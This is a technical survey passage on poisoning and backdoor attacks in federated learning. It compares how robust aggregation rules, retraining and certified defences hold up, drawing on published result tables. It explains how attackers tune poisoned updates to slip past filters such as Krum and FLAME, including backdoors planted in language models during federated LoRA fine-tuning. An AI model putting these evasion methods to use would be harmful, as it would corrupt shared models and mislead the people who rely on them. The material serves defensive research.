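Deep networks don't separate the two tasks so neatly, but the measurements point the same way. For their backdoor attack, Baruch and colleagues limited every parameter to 0.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the untargeted attack. With 24% of clients malicious and a white square as the trigger, they got these results, in percent:

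| Rule | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 attack success | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack, the models reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor barely reduced accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by up to about 8 points on CIFAR-10, where the network was small for the task. The defences again helped the attacker, because the filters didn't dilute the poisoned updates the way averaging did.

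### Training a backdoor under a limit

The usual way to keep a backdoored update within limits is to build the limit into training. In constrain-and-scale, Bagdasaryan and colleagues have the malicious client minimise

α × (error on ordinary and backdoor inputs) + (1 − α) × (deviation from what the server considers normal)

where a lower α gives more weight to staying inconspicuous. The second term can be whatever the server measures, such as Euclidean distance or cosine distance. Baruch and colleagues refined it by dividing each parameter's change by its own allowance, zσ, so that a parameter on which honest clients disagree can move further than one on which they agree.

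If the server checks only magnitude, the attacker can use an easier method called train-and-scale. The attacker trains the backdoor without constraint, then scales the update to the permitted length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this works better than constrain-and-scale against simple magnitude tests, because unconstrained training enlarges the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale gave a stronger backdoor against more sophisticated tests.

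FLAME resisted constrain-and-scale in its original tests. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack aimed at FLAME's limits on length and direction. The attacker keeps the poisoned update short enough that median clipping doesn't shorten it, then rotates it towards an average honest update. The rotation stops as soon as the poisoned update's largest cosine distance from any honest update is no greater than the largest among honest updates, because rotating further would weaken the backdoor. With 10% of clients malicious, the attack success rate under FLAME was 79% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on Fashion-MNIST, and main-task accuracy was as high as without an attack. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) had success rates of 18% and 1% on the same datasets.

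Yang, Li and colleagues also report that an untargeted attack modelled on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's fails completely against FLAME, which fits the idea that backdoors need less room than untargeted attacks do. However, their summary of FLAME describes clipping before clustering and doesn't mention the noise, which FLAME relies on to handle poisoned updates close to the honest ones. The results are therefore good evidence against the clustering and clipping, but weaker evidence against the complete defence.

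### One limit for each layer

Honest updates change some layers of a network far more than others, and backdoor training has a different pattern. Scaling down a whole backdoored update to meet a limit on total length can therefore shrink some layers more than necessary. For example, if the honest lengths of two layers are 4 and 0.2 and the backdoored lengths are 12 and 0.3, scaling the whole update to the honest length gives about 4 and 0.1. If the attacker instead limits each layer separately, it can send 4 and 0.2, which doubles the change to the second layer.

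*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that bases the limits for its update on the last change to the global model. Every client can compute this change by subtracting the previous global model from the current one. After each pass over its data, the attacker scales down any layer of its update whose norm is larger than that of the same layer in the global change.

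The resulting update is often closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. The global change is an average, which cancels part of the noise, so it is shorter than a typical honest update. Two roughly perpendicular honest updates of length L are about 1.41 × L apart, but a much shorter update is only about L from each of them.

Yang, Yan and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients per round, exactly one of them malicious, and non-IID data. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack success rates are averages over the last ten rounds.

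| Defence | Attack success, no limits | Attack success, layer limits | Honest updates accepted | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 3.6 | 97.0 | 38 | 68 |
| FLAME | 7.0 | 97.5 | 64 | 88 |
| Multi-Metrics | 3.9 | 97.5 | 25 | 79 |
| DnC | 4.0 | 97.3 | 78 | 99 |

The last two columns are for the attack with layer limits. Every defence accepted the malicious client more often than the average honest one.

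Limiting each layer separately mainly preserved the strength of the backdoor. With a different network, VGG19, FLAME accepted the malicious update in 90% of rounds under either kind of limit, but the attack success rate was 45.8% when the attacker limited the whole update and 97.5% when the attacker limited each layer. It is odd that limiting the whole update helps the attacker get past FLAME at all, since shortening a vector doesn't change its direction. Either the repeated shortening during training changed the update's final direction, or this version of FLAME compared whole models, where a short update is hard to detect.

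### Learning from what the server let through

All of these attackers compute a limit and stay inside it. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that finds the limit by trial and error, using only the global model that the server publishes.

In each round, the attacker tries to tell whether its last update got through. It trains a few small models on its own data, some with the backdoor and some without, and then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their outputs on images with the trigger. When it shows the same images to the global model, the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for how backdoored the model looks. The attacker's next loss is

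(error on poisoned data) + α × (distance from the global model)

where α is 1 minus the average score over recent rounds. If the score has averaged 0.2, α is 0.8, and the attacker concentrates on blending in. As the backdoor takes hold, α falls and the attacker poisons harder.

The attacker could use a simpler measure, which is how often the global model already gives the wrong answer. McGaughey and colleagues found this less useful because that rate doesn't rise right after an update gets through, so the attacker stays cautious for too long.

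Their experiments used ten clients with IID data and one attacker, who took part in every round. They set every defence that has such a setting to withstand one attacker. These are the attack success rates for ordinary data poisoning and for the adaptive attack, in percent:

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, data poisoning | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, data poisoning | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
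| Krum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 3.1 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 96.1 | 0.8 | 82.1 |
| AlignIns | 0.2 | 98.4 | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| Median | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| FoolsGold | 98.8 | 98.6 | 47.0 | 47.5 |

The attack gained most against the rules that had stopped data poisoning by excluding clients. Krum fared worst because when it selects the attacker's update, that update becomes the whole change to the model. FoolsGold already had no defence against a lone attacker. The median gives the attacker less informative feedback because it is hard to tell whether its update had any effect.

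McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring distance from the global model and report the best one for each defence. An attacker who doesn't know the defence can't make that choice, so the table somewhat overstates what such an attacker can do. With cosine similarity, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded less than 4% of the time against Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AlignIns. With Euclidean distance, it succeeded every time against Krum and about 80% to 90% of the time against Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Euclidean distance is a sensible default, so an attacker who didn't know the defence would still have beaten these three rules by using it.

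### Sitting on the edge

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, apply the same idea to untargeted attacks. They sort defences by the type of boundary between good and bad updates. Defences with a hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum and DnC, either include an update or exclude it. Those with a semi-soft or soft boundary, such as FoolsGold, reduce an update's weight. The attacker can't see the current round's honest updates, so it takes the last global change as the centre of the accepted region. For a hard boundary, it looks for an update that is at least a minimum distance from the centre but within a set angle of it, then changes the signs of some of the values. In the next round, it repeats this around the new centre.

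The tests used 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10, more than in most tests, with a tenth taking part in each round. Zhao, Shi and colleagues define an attack's success rate as 1 minus accuracy, which is the model's error rate. The table shows these error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, where 90% is random guessing. The middle column is the worst result from six earlier attacks, including A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum.

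| Defence | Worst of six earlier attacks | Boundary-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 90.0 | 45.6 |
| Bulyan | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| DnC | 57.2 | 84.6 |
| FoolsGold | 27.3 | 90.0 |
| FLAME | 76.5 | 17.9 |
| RoseAgg, another weighting rule | 43.6 | 19.9 |

The new attack did the most damage to FoolsGold, which had held up fairly well against the others. Against Multi-Krum, Min-Max was much stronger than the new attack in Zhao, Shi and colleagues' own results. FLAME kept the error below 18% against the new attack and below 16% against five of the other six. The exception was FedPerturb, which alters only a small number of chosen parameters. No attack in the table is the worst case for every defence, so a defence that survives a recent attack may still fail against an older one.

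### What the attacker has to know

The attacks differ a great deal in the information they need:

| Attack | The server's rule | Honest updates in the current round |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Not needed | Estimated from the attacker's own clients |
| Fang and colleagues | Known or assumed | Seen or estimated |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | Not needed | Seen or estimated |
| Constrain-and-scale | The kind of test | Not needed |
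| Yang, Li and colleagues on FLAME | Known, or not needed in a weaker version | Seen or estimated |
| Layer limits | Not needed | Not needed, as the last global change replaces them |
| Stealth by Conformity | Helps in choosing the distance measure | Not needed |
| Boundary-adaptive | The kind of boundary | The last global change replaces them |

The strongest assumption here is that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which few real attackers could do. With IID data, an attacker with m clients can instead train them honestly and average the results, which gives the true mean plus noise of variance σ²/m in each parameter. The squared distance from the poisoned update to an honest one then becomes (1 + 1/m + z²)dσ². With 12 clients, the largest z that keeps this distance below the distance between honest updates falls only from 1 to about 0.96. With one client it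 falls to 0, because the attacker's estimate is as noisy as any honest update. An attacker with one client would need more data or larger batches to use a z above 0.

The attacks lost similarly little strength in most cases. When Fang and colleagues' attacker could see only its own 20 clients, the error rate on MNIST was 75% instead of 77% for Krum, 14% instead of 23% for the trimmed mean, and 28% instead of 32% for the median. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 tests, the tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 43.1 points instead of 43.6, and the one on the trimmed mean lowered it by 45.0 instead of 45.8. The difference was larger for Bulyan, which lost 34.6 points instead of 45.6, although Min-Sum still lowered its accuracy by 41.1.

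An attacker that can't see the honest updates has more trouble guessing them when clients' data differ. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, the tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by only 2.9 when it didn't. For the same attack on Multi-Krum, the loss fell from 78.8 to 57.1 points. But Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 79.5 points, from 86.6%, in both cases. Non-IID data thus protected Krum, but not Multi-Krum, from the uninformed attacker, though Krum's accuracy on these data was only 69.3% even without an attack.

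Yang, Li and colleagues separated the two kinds of knowledge in their attack on FLAME. These are the attack success rates with 2% of clients malicious, in percent:

| The attacker knows | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and the honest updates | 61 | 65 | 64 |
| Only the honest updates | 53 | 60 | 58 |
| Only the rule | 57 | 53 | 60 |
| Neither | 43 | 48 | 51 |

An attacker who knew neither the defence nor the honest updates still planted a backdoor that worked about half the time. Lacking both lowered its success rate by 13 to 18 percentage points. Controlling more clients made up for this on Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, where an attacker with 10% of the clients and no knowledge of either reached success rates of 77% and 82%.

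## Can other kinds of defence close the gap that remains?

The attacks on Krum, FLAME and the other tests succeed because the poisoned update is close enough to the honest ones to enter the average. The server could still repair the model after training, or organise training so that a few clients can't decide any single prediction.

### Large deviations and weak backdoors

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Lucas Fenaux and colleagues at the University of Waterloo argue for combining an outlier test with a repair step. Their argument uses one number, δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

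- Outlier tests such as Krum and norm bounding work better when δ is large. Above some value δ₁, they stop the backdoor.
- Retraining the finished model on clean data works better when δ is small, because a weakly embedded backdoor takes only a small change to remove. Below some value δ₂, retraining removes it.

Suppose that a test stops every attack with δ above δ₁ = 3, and that retraining removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂ = 2. If the server does both, the attacker has to keep δ between 2 and 3. If δ₂ were as large as δ₁, the attacker would have no range left.

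Fenaux and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that such a combination, with the right parameters, "must succeed against any attack". In the latest version, they treat this as a conjecture. The argument does not determine the size of δ₁ or δ₂, so experiments are needed to show how much room remains.

### An attacker with full information

To measure that room, Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every honest update before sending its own and knows the server's rule and all its settings. This attacker looks for the largest update in the direction of the backdoor that the rule accepts. A defence that withstands the best attack under these conditions will also withstand weaker attackers.

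Against Krum, the attack works as follows:

1. The malicious clients train backdoored models and average their updates, giving w_m. All of them will send the same vector, which lowers their Krum scores.
2. The attacker averages the honest updates, giving w_b.
3. Every malicious client sends α × w_m + (1 − α) × w_b, with α as large as Krum allows.

With a single malicious client among 20, Krum selected the attacker's update in every round. The value of α stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so about half of each poisoned update was the honest average.

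The attack therefore made the model better at its main task. Krum normally applies one client's noisy update, but the attacker's update contains the average of 19 honest ones. In CIFAR-10 results from an earlier version of the paper, the model trained with Krum reached about 80% accuracy under this attack, compared with about 70% under an ordinary backdoor attack that Krum rejected. Monitoring accuracy on the server would not have revealed the attack.

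Norm bounding is easier to attack, because the attacker only needs to know the bound and scale its update to that length. With eight malicious clients out of 20, the backdoor succeeded at every bound Fenaux and colleagues tried. Tighter bounds delayed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, which all took part in every round and held equal random shares of the images. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as defeated when the attack success rate exceeds 50%. One malicious client was enough to defeat Krum or norm bounding, two defeated FLAME, and four defeated Multi-Metrics. FLAME and Multi-Metrics assume only that malicious clients are a minority, yet these attacks defeated both with well under half the clients malicious.

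Fenaux and colleagues argue that six further defences would also fail, including FoolsGold combined with Krum, but they did not test them. The argument is plausible for that pair, since a lone attacker has no accomplice for FoolsGold to detect and one client is enough to defeat Krum. But an update that contains the honest average resembles every honest client's update, so FoolsGold might reduce the weight of the attacker or of the honest clients. In an earlier version of the paper, they made a similar conjecture about MESAS, a filter that uses several statistics at once, but said they couldn't check it because no code was public.

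### Retraining on clean data

In the repair step, after federated training ends, the server continues to train the global model on its own small, clean dataset. The dataset contains no triggers, so this training does not reinforce the backdoor.

Ordinary retraining often leaves a backdoor in place, so Fenaux and colleagues started from super-fine-tuning, a method for models trained in one place. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, and the high rates disturb what the model has learned. On federated models, it destroyed the accuracy without removing the backdoor. They fixed this by clipping the gradient in each of the server's own training steps. (This is separate from clipping clients' updates.)

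Clipped fine-tuning lowered the success rate of one attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning from 95.5% to 35.7%, with eight malicious clients out of 20. It did much worse against the full-information attacker. An earlier version reports results for eight models, which differed in the number of malicious clients and the kind of trigger. Clipped fine-tuning alone brought the attack success rate below 50% in only one of them.

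The combinations did better. In the latest version, the server retrained on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set, and three combinations of a test with clipped fine-tuning remained undefeated with eight malicious clients out of 20. Attacks still succeeded 13.7%, 26.9% and 35.5% of the time. Main-task accuracy was 74.9% to 79.6%, compared with about 83% to 85% for the undefended model, a loss of roughly 4 to 10 percentage points.

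An earlier version shows how much the choice of test matters. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after retraining on 2,000 images, for a small pixel-pattern trigger. Median of means averages clients in random groups and takes the median of the group averages for each parameter, much like bucketing followed by the median.

| Test used during training | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 8 |
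|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 98.7 |
| Norm bounding | 17.3 | 40.3 | 67.9 | 84.0 |
| Median of means | 4.8 | 84.7 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| Krum | 11.7 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 36.3 |

Before retraining, the success rate was at least 90% in every case except median of means with one malicious client, where the attack had already failed.

Krum is the weakest of these rules when used alone, but the most effective when combined with retraining. One likely reason is that it forces the attacker to mix a large share of the honest average into its update. Norm bounding limits the length of the poisoned update but lets it point entirely towards the backdoor, and such updates can accumulate in the model over many rounds.

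### How much the combinations prove

"Undefeated" here means an attack success rate below 50%. At 35.5%, more than a third of the attacker's inputs produce the answer the attacker wants. By comparison, attacks that failed outright in these experiments had success rates of roughly 1% to 6%. An attacker who can submit several triggered images would soon find one that works.

In the norm-bounding results, the attacker sends updates of the maximum permitted length whether it controls one client or eight. But retraining removed the backdoor with one or two malicious clients and failed with four or eight. So the limits δ₁ and δ₂ depend on the number of malicious clients, and probably on the task and the trigger.

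The principle behind *Hammer and Anvil*, that retraining removes any sufficiently weak backdoor, doesn't hold for every model. In the one-layer digit classifier with a white square as its trigger, retraining on clean images never changes the weights that carry the backdoor, so it can't remove the backdoor however small δ is. Retraining does disturb backdoors in deep networks, because they mix their inputs much more.

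Another weakness is that the formal argument in the latest version assumes the attacks are optimal, and there is reason to doubt that. The attack on Krum chooses a backdoored update, then searches the straight line between it and the honest average for the point furthest from the average that Krum accepts. But that point may not plant the strongest backdoor, as the attack with a separate limit for each layer showed. An attacker could also choose a direction that makes the backdoor hard to remove by retraining. Fenaux and colleagues tested an attack designed to survive retraining, but only against retraining without an outlier test.

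The evidence comes from a few image settings with 20 clients. In an earlier version, the combination with Krum also worked on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where accuracy after retraining was 73% to 74%. On MNIST it reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 9% and 24%, while lowering accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Fenaux and colleagues suggest testing text and audio next.

The server also needs clean data from the same distribution as the clients'. With 500 images instead of 2,000, the combination with Krum removed the pixel-pattern backdoor at least as well in most cases, but accuracy fell to between 59% and 64%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the smaller set and overwrites more of what it had learned. More clean data improves accuracy but reduces the need for federated learning. On MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean images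 reached 94.7% accuracy, less than three percentage points below the full procedure's worst result.

According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), defences that act after training typically rely on a small clean dataset at the server, have little knowledge of the trigger, and lose accuracy when they remove the backdoor.

### A certificate based on noise

All of these results depend on the attacks that researchers thought to try. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack by malicious clients within stated limits will change a prediction. The certificate's usefulness depends on those limits.

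*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a federated model by adding noise to its parameters. After averaging the updates in each round, the server scales the global model down to length ρ if it is longer, then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and returns the label most of them predict.

The proof compares training with and without the backdoor. Because of the noise, each process yields a spread of possible models instead of a single one. If the two spreads overlap enough, the majority of the copies must predict the same label in both. The permitted difference, as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), is

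−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

where p_A is the share of copies that vote for the winning label and p_B the share for the runner-up. If these are 70% and 10%, the divergence can be at most about 0.32. A more decisive vote allows a larger difference.

From this, Xie and colleagues derive a radius for each input. The prediction is safe if the trigger changes each poisoned training example by less than this radius. The radius grows with more noise and shrinks with a stronger attack. It falls to a tenth if the attackers multiply their updates by 100 instead of 10, and it halves if there are twice as many equally strong attackers.

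The guarantee doesn't cover everything that f malicious clients could do. It assumes that:

- the attackers strike together in a single round and follow the normal training procedure on poisoned data, apart from scaling up their updates
- the trigger, the share of poisoned examples and the scaling factor are all limited
- the loss is convex, which excludes neural networks

The CRFL experiments used logistic regression on MNIST, EMNIST and loan records. CRFL's guarantee does not cover a malicious client that sends an arbitrary vector. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy against arbitrary attacks and found that the share of inputs CRFL could certify as correct fell to zero with one malicious client.

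One of CRFL's more attractive results is also of little practical use. In theory, each later round of clean training shrinks the difference between the two spreads by the factor 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so enough rounds would erase any backdoor. If ρ is three times σ, the factor is 0.9973, and 100 rounds leave 76% of the difference. But Cao and colleagues used ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01 as CRFL's default settings. The ratio is then 1,500, and the factor is so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would help.

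Increasing σ would make the factor smaller but the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found this trade-off when testing CRFL against backdoor attacks. Noise that clients add for their own privacy doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that it can hide poisoned updates from outlier tests.

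### A certificate based on voting

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how many models each client can influence. In FLCert, the server divides the clients into N separate groups and trains one model per group with any federated learning method. For each input, the output is the most common label among the N models' predictions. A malicious client can completely corrupt its own group's model but cannot affect the others.

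The server assigns clients to groups by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to their user IDs, so a client can't choose its group. Suppose there are 500 models, one per group, and 380 classify an image as a 7 and 60 as a 1. Each malicious client can change at most one vote from 7 to 1, which reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 159 such changes, 7 still wins by 221 to 219. The next change produces a tie, which FLCert awards to the lower label, 1. The prediction is therefore certified against any attack by up to 159 malicious clients.

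Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number is possible without further assumptions about how the groups train. The guarantee holds whatever the size or direction of updates, the loss or the clients' data. It also covers backdoors, because the attacker can at most control every vote of the groups it has entered. With 1,000 clients holding IID MNIST data, 500 groups and 100 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 81%, meaning that at least 81% of test images would be classified correctly under any attack.

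The drawback is that each model learns from few clients, in this case two on average. With no attackers, a single model trained on all the clients was more accurate. Using more groups lets the defence tolerate more attackers but makes each model worse. The server also has to store all N models and run them for every prediction, although the clients do not need to do more work than in ordinary federated learning.

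Voting among N groups can never certify a prediction against more than N/2 malicious clients, because that many can at least tie a unanimous vote. The server would need at least 16 groups to withstand the eight malicious clients out of 20 in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, and most clients would then train alone. Voting therefore suits systems with many clients and a small malicious share. It also needs stable identities, since each extra account an attacker registers may corrupt another group.

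The groups can still use outlier tests. Cao and colleagues tried Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust as the training method. The trimmed mean and the median gave about the same certified accuracy as plain averaging. Krum's was lower, because it uses only one client's update per round. FLTrust's was the highest when few clients were malicious, probably because its clean dataset helps small groups learn.

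Non-IID data weaken this defence as well, though for a different reason. If no client in a random group has images of 4s, the group's model can't recognise them and votes for another label, which narrows the correct label's lead. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with 100 clients, each holding 50 images covering only two digits. They had every client train briefly, clustered the updates to estimate which clients held similar data, and put one client from each cluster into each group. This produced 20 groups of five clients, and each group had data for all ten digits.

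Without attackers, this method reached 90.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 89.7% for FLCert's random groups. Its certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two for the random groups. The certified accuracy of a single global model fell to almost zero with one malicious client.

However, this approach makes the server rely on clients' updates again. FLCert's proof works because a malicious client can't affect the groups it isn't in. In CARVY-FL, a client that sends a misleading update during the clustering step may end up in a different cluster, as Nakada and colleagues acknowledge. The misleading update could also shift the boundaries between clusters, moving honest clients to other groups and changing the models of groups that contain no attacker. The certified figures come from training with honest clients only and assume fixed groups,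 so they don't cover attacks on the grouping.

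## Do the tests work under the conditions of deployed systems?

Most of the experiments so far had between 10 and 100 clients, a tenth to a half of them malicious, and a server that could inspect every update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) compared such experiments with real federated learning systems and found little resemblance.

### Many clients and few attackers

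The table shows what they consider realistic, next to the settings they found in earlier work on untargeted attacks.

| | Earlier research | Phones and other devices | Groups of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction | All |
| Malicious share | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% with poisoned data, 0.01% with altered updates | Some users of each organisation send it bad data |

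They argue that controlling a large share of phones would cost an attacker too much. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. To alter updates, an attacker has to break into each device, hide from anti-abuse software and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the app. An attacker with those skills could earn more from advertising fraud or stolen passwords. An insider with access to that many phones could probably control the server too, and no server-side defence covers that case. Poisoning a phone's data takes less access, so the estimated share of compromised phones is ten times higher for that attack.

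The two percentages are informed guesses based on surveys and conversations with practitioners. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, an amount a government could afford. They also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, which removes the sybils that FoolsGold was designed to stop.

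Defences that rely on a client's history are hard to use in systems of this size. If 1,000 phones out of a million take part in each of 1,000 rounds, each phone takes part once on average. FoolsGold's running totals and worker momentum then have almost no past updates to combine.

### How well cheap defences did

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round, on handwriting (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 and shopping records (Purchase). They tested plain averaging, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against earlier attacks and two stronger ones of their own. In the first, malicious clients train on mislabelled data and adjust how much of it they use so that the update passes the server's rule. In the second, they train the model to do worse on ordinary data, then scale the update to the length that does the most damage under that rule.

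With malicious shares in the realistic range, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point under the three robust rules, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 1% malicious clients, the drop was still below one point in most settings. Norm bounding did as well as the two more complicated rules. In a 5,000-round run where 0.1% of clients altered their updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy and norm bounding lost less than five points. Limiting how much data each client may train on also stopped most of the data poisoning.

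Random selection limits the harm that a few malicious clients can do. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, a malicious client appears about once in 200 rounds. With norm bounding, its update can move the average by at most a fiftieth of the bound, and honest clients usually have many rounds to undo the change before another malicious client is drawn.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report in their introduction that altered updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, but later put the FEMNIST loss at about two points. They also record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined by one enormous update late in training would keep its earlier score.

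The number of clients per round also matters. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round has 5,000 clients, about 39% of rounds include at least one malicious client, and under plain averaging one is enough to poison the model. Limiting the length of each update removes this risk with almost no downside.

### Backdoors and small groups

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, because these affect every user and because an operator without a reliable benchmark may never notice a loss of a few points of accuracy. Their result may not carry over to backdoors, which need smaller changes and are undone less by honest training. Rare participation should also make backdoors harder to plant, but they didn't measure this.

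For federated learning among organisations, "Back to the Drawing Board" tested only poisoned data. It simulated 50 organisations whose users sent them mislabelled records, and even plain averaging lost no accuracy. It dismissed altered updates without testing them, on the grounds that banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and that an attacker would have to stay inside one of their systems for a long time without being noticed.

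This is a reasonable argument about how likely an attack is, but it doesn't cover the damage an attack would do. In a group of 20 hospitals, one malicious member is 5% of the clients, 500 times the share assumed for phones, and takes part in every round. The full-information attacker needed only one client in 20 to get a backdoor past Krum.

### Backdoor defences on equal terms

Backdoor experiments have been hard to compare because each paper chose its own settings. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences. Some papers let an attacker take part once, others at fixed intervals or in every round. Some give all malicious clients the same data, which strengthens certain attacks.

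Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published code. Most attacks add the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can only change the original image. One attack, A3FL, produced pixel values that no real image could have, and it became much weaker when they corrected this. The code for another attack contained an error that disabled a rival defence.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits its trigger among the malicious clients, originally had all of them take part at the same time, a condition that greatly favoured the attack. When the server instead chose clients at random, DBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for an undivided trigger of the same size.

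BackFed runs every attack and defence in one framework. In the main experiments:

- 10% of clients were malicious, each with its own data, and the server chose clients at random.
- The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds.
- Malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples.
- The server had no clean data, and the attacker didn't know the server's rule.
- Every defence first ran without an attack for a while, so that the model could adjust to it.

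The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 100 clients and ten per round. The rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack, except in the column for a single scaled attack. The last column is main-task accuracy on FEMNIST without any attack.

| Rule | Fixed trigger | Split trigger | Rare inputs | Optimised trigger (A3FL) | Fixed trigger, one scaled attack | FEMNIST accuracy |
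|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | – | 72.5 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.2 |
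| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | – | 72.6 |

Norm clipping completely stopped the single scaled attack but hardly weakened most of the attacks spread over many rounds. This supports using it in systems where a malicious client rarely appears, and is consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings on untargeted attacks.

Krum and Multi-Krum did best against patient attackers, but these attackers did not try to evade Krum. Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious clients in each round, which no real server knows. With that number, Multi-Krum caught about 83% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, where each client is a different writer, it caught 26% of the malicious updates with the fixed trigger.

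FLAME did worse than plain averaging in most of these tests. Under the fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious, although about one client in ten was, so rejecting clients at random would have been more accurate. On FEMNIST, it rejected 39% of honest updates in rounds with no attacker. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues reported attack success rates of 0% in their own experiments, though the attacks differed.

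FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy on FEMNIST without an attack, probably because it penalised honest clients that resembled one another. It may have done the same in the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its triggers, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against every rule in the table that was tested against it. Optimised triggers of this kind succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because they already cause an honestly trained model to misclassify inputs. Inspecting updates can't prevent that part of the attack.

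### Fine-tuning language models together

Several organisations may want to adapt a large language model to their work without pooling their documents. Usually each client keeps the original model fixed, trains only small added matrices, a method called LoRA, and sends those to the server. These updates are still large. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.8 million trained parameters for LLaMA2-7B, out of about 6.7 billion in total.

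One evaluation of FLAME used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and a backdoor that makes the model respond negatively. FLAME caught between 7.5% and 31% of the malicious updates, depending on the attack, and rejected 40% to 61% of the honest ones. With LLaMA, the backdoor worked more often under FLAME than under plain averaging in four of the five attacks.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the updates. Honest clients fine-tune on different material, so their updates scatter, while malicious clients share one goal and send similar updates. FLAME's clustering requires a majority, here six clients, and can easily reach it by grouping the four malicious clients with two honest ones.

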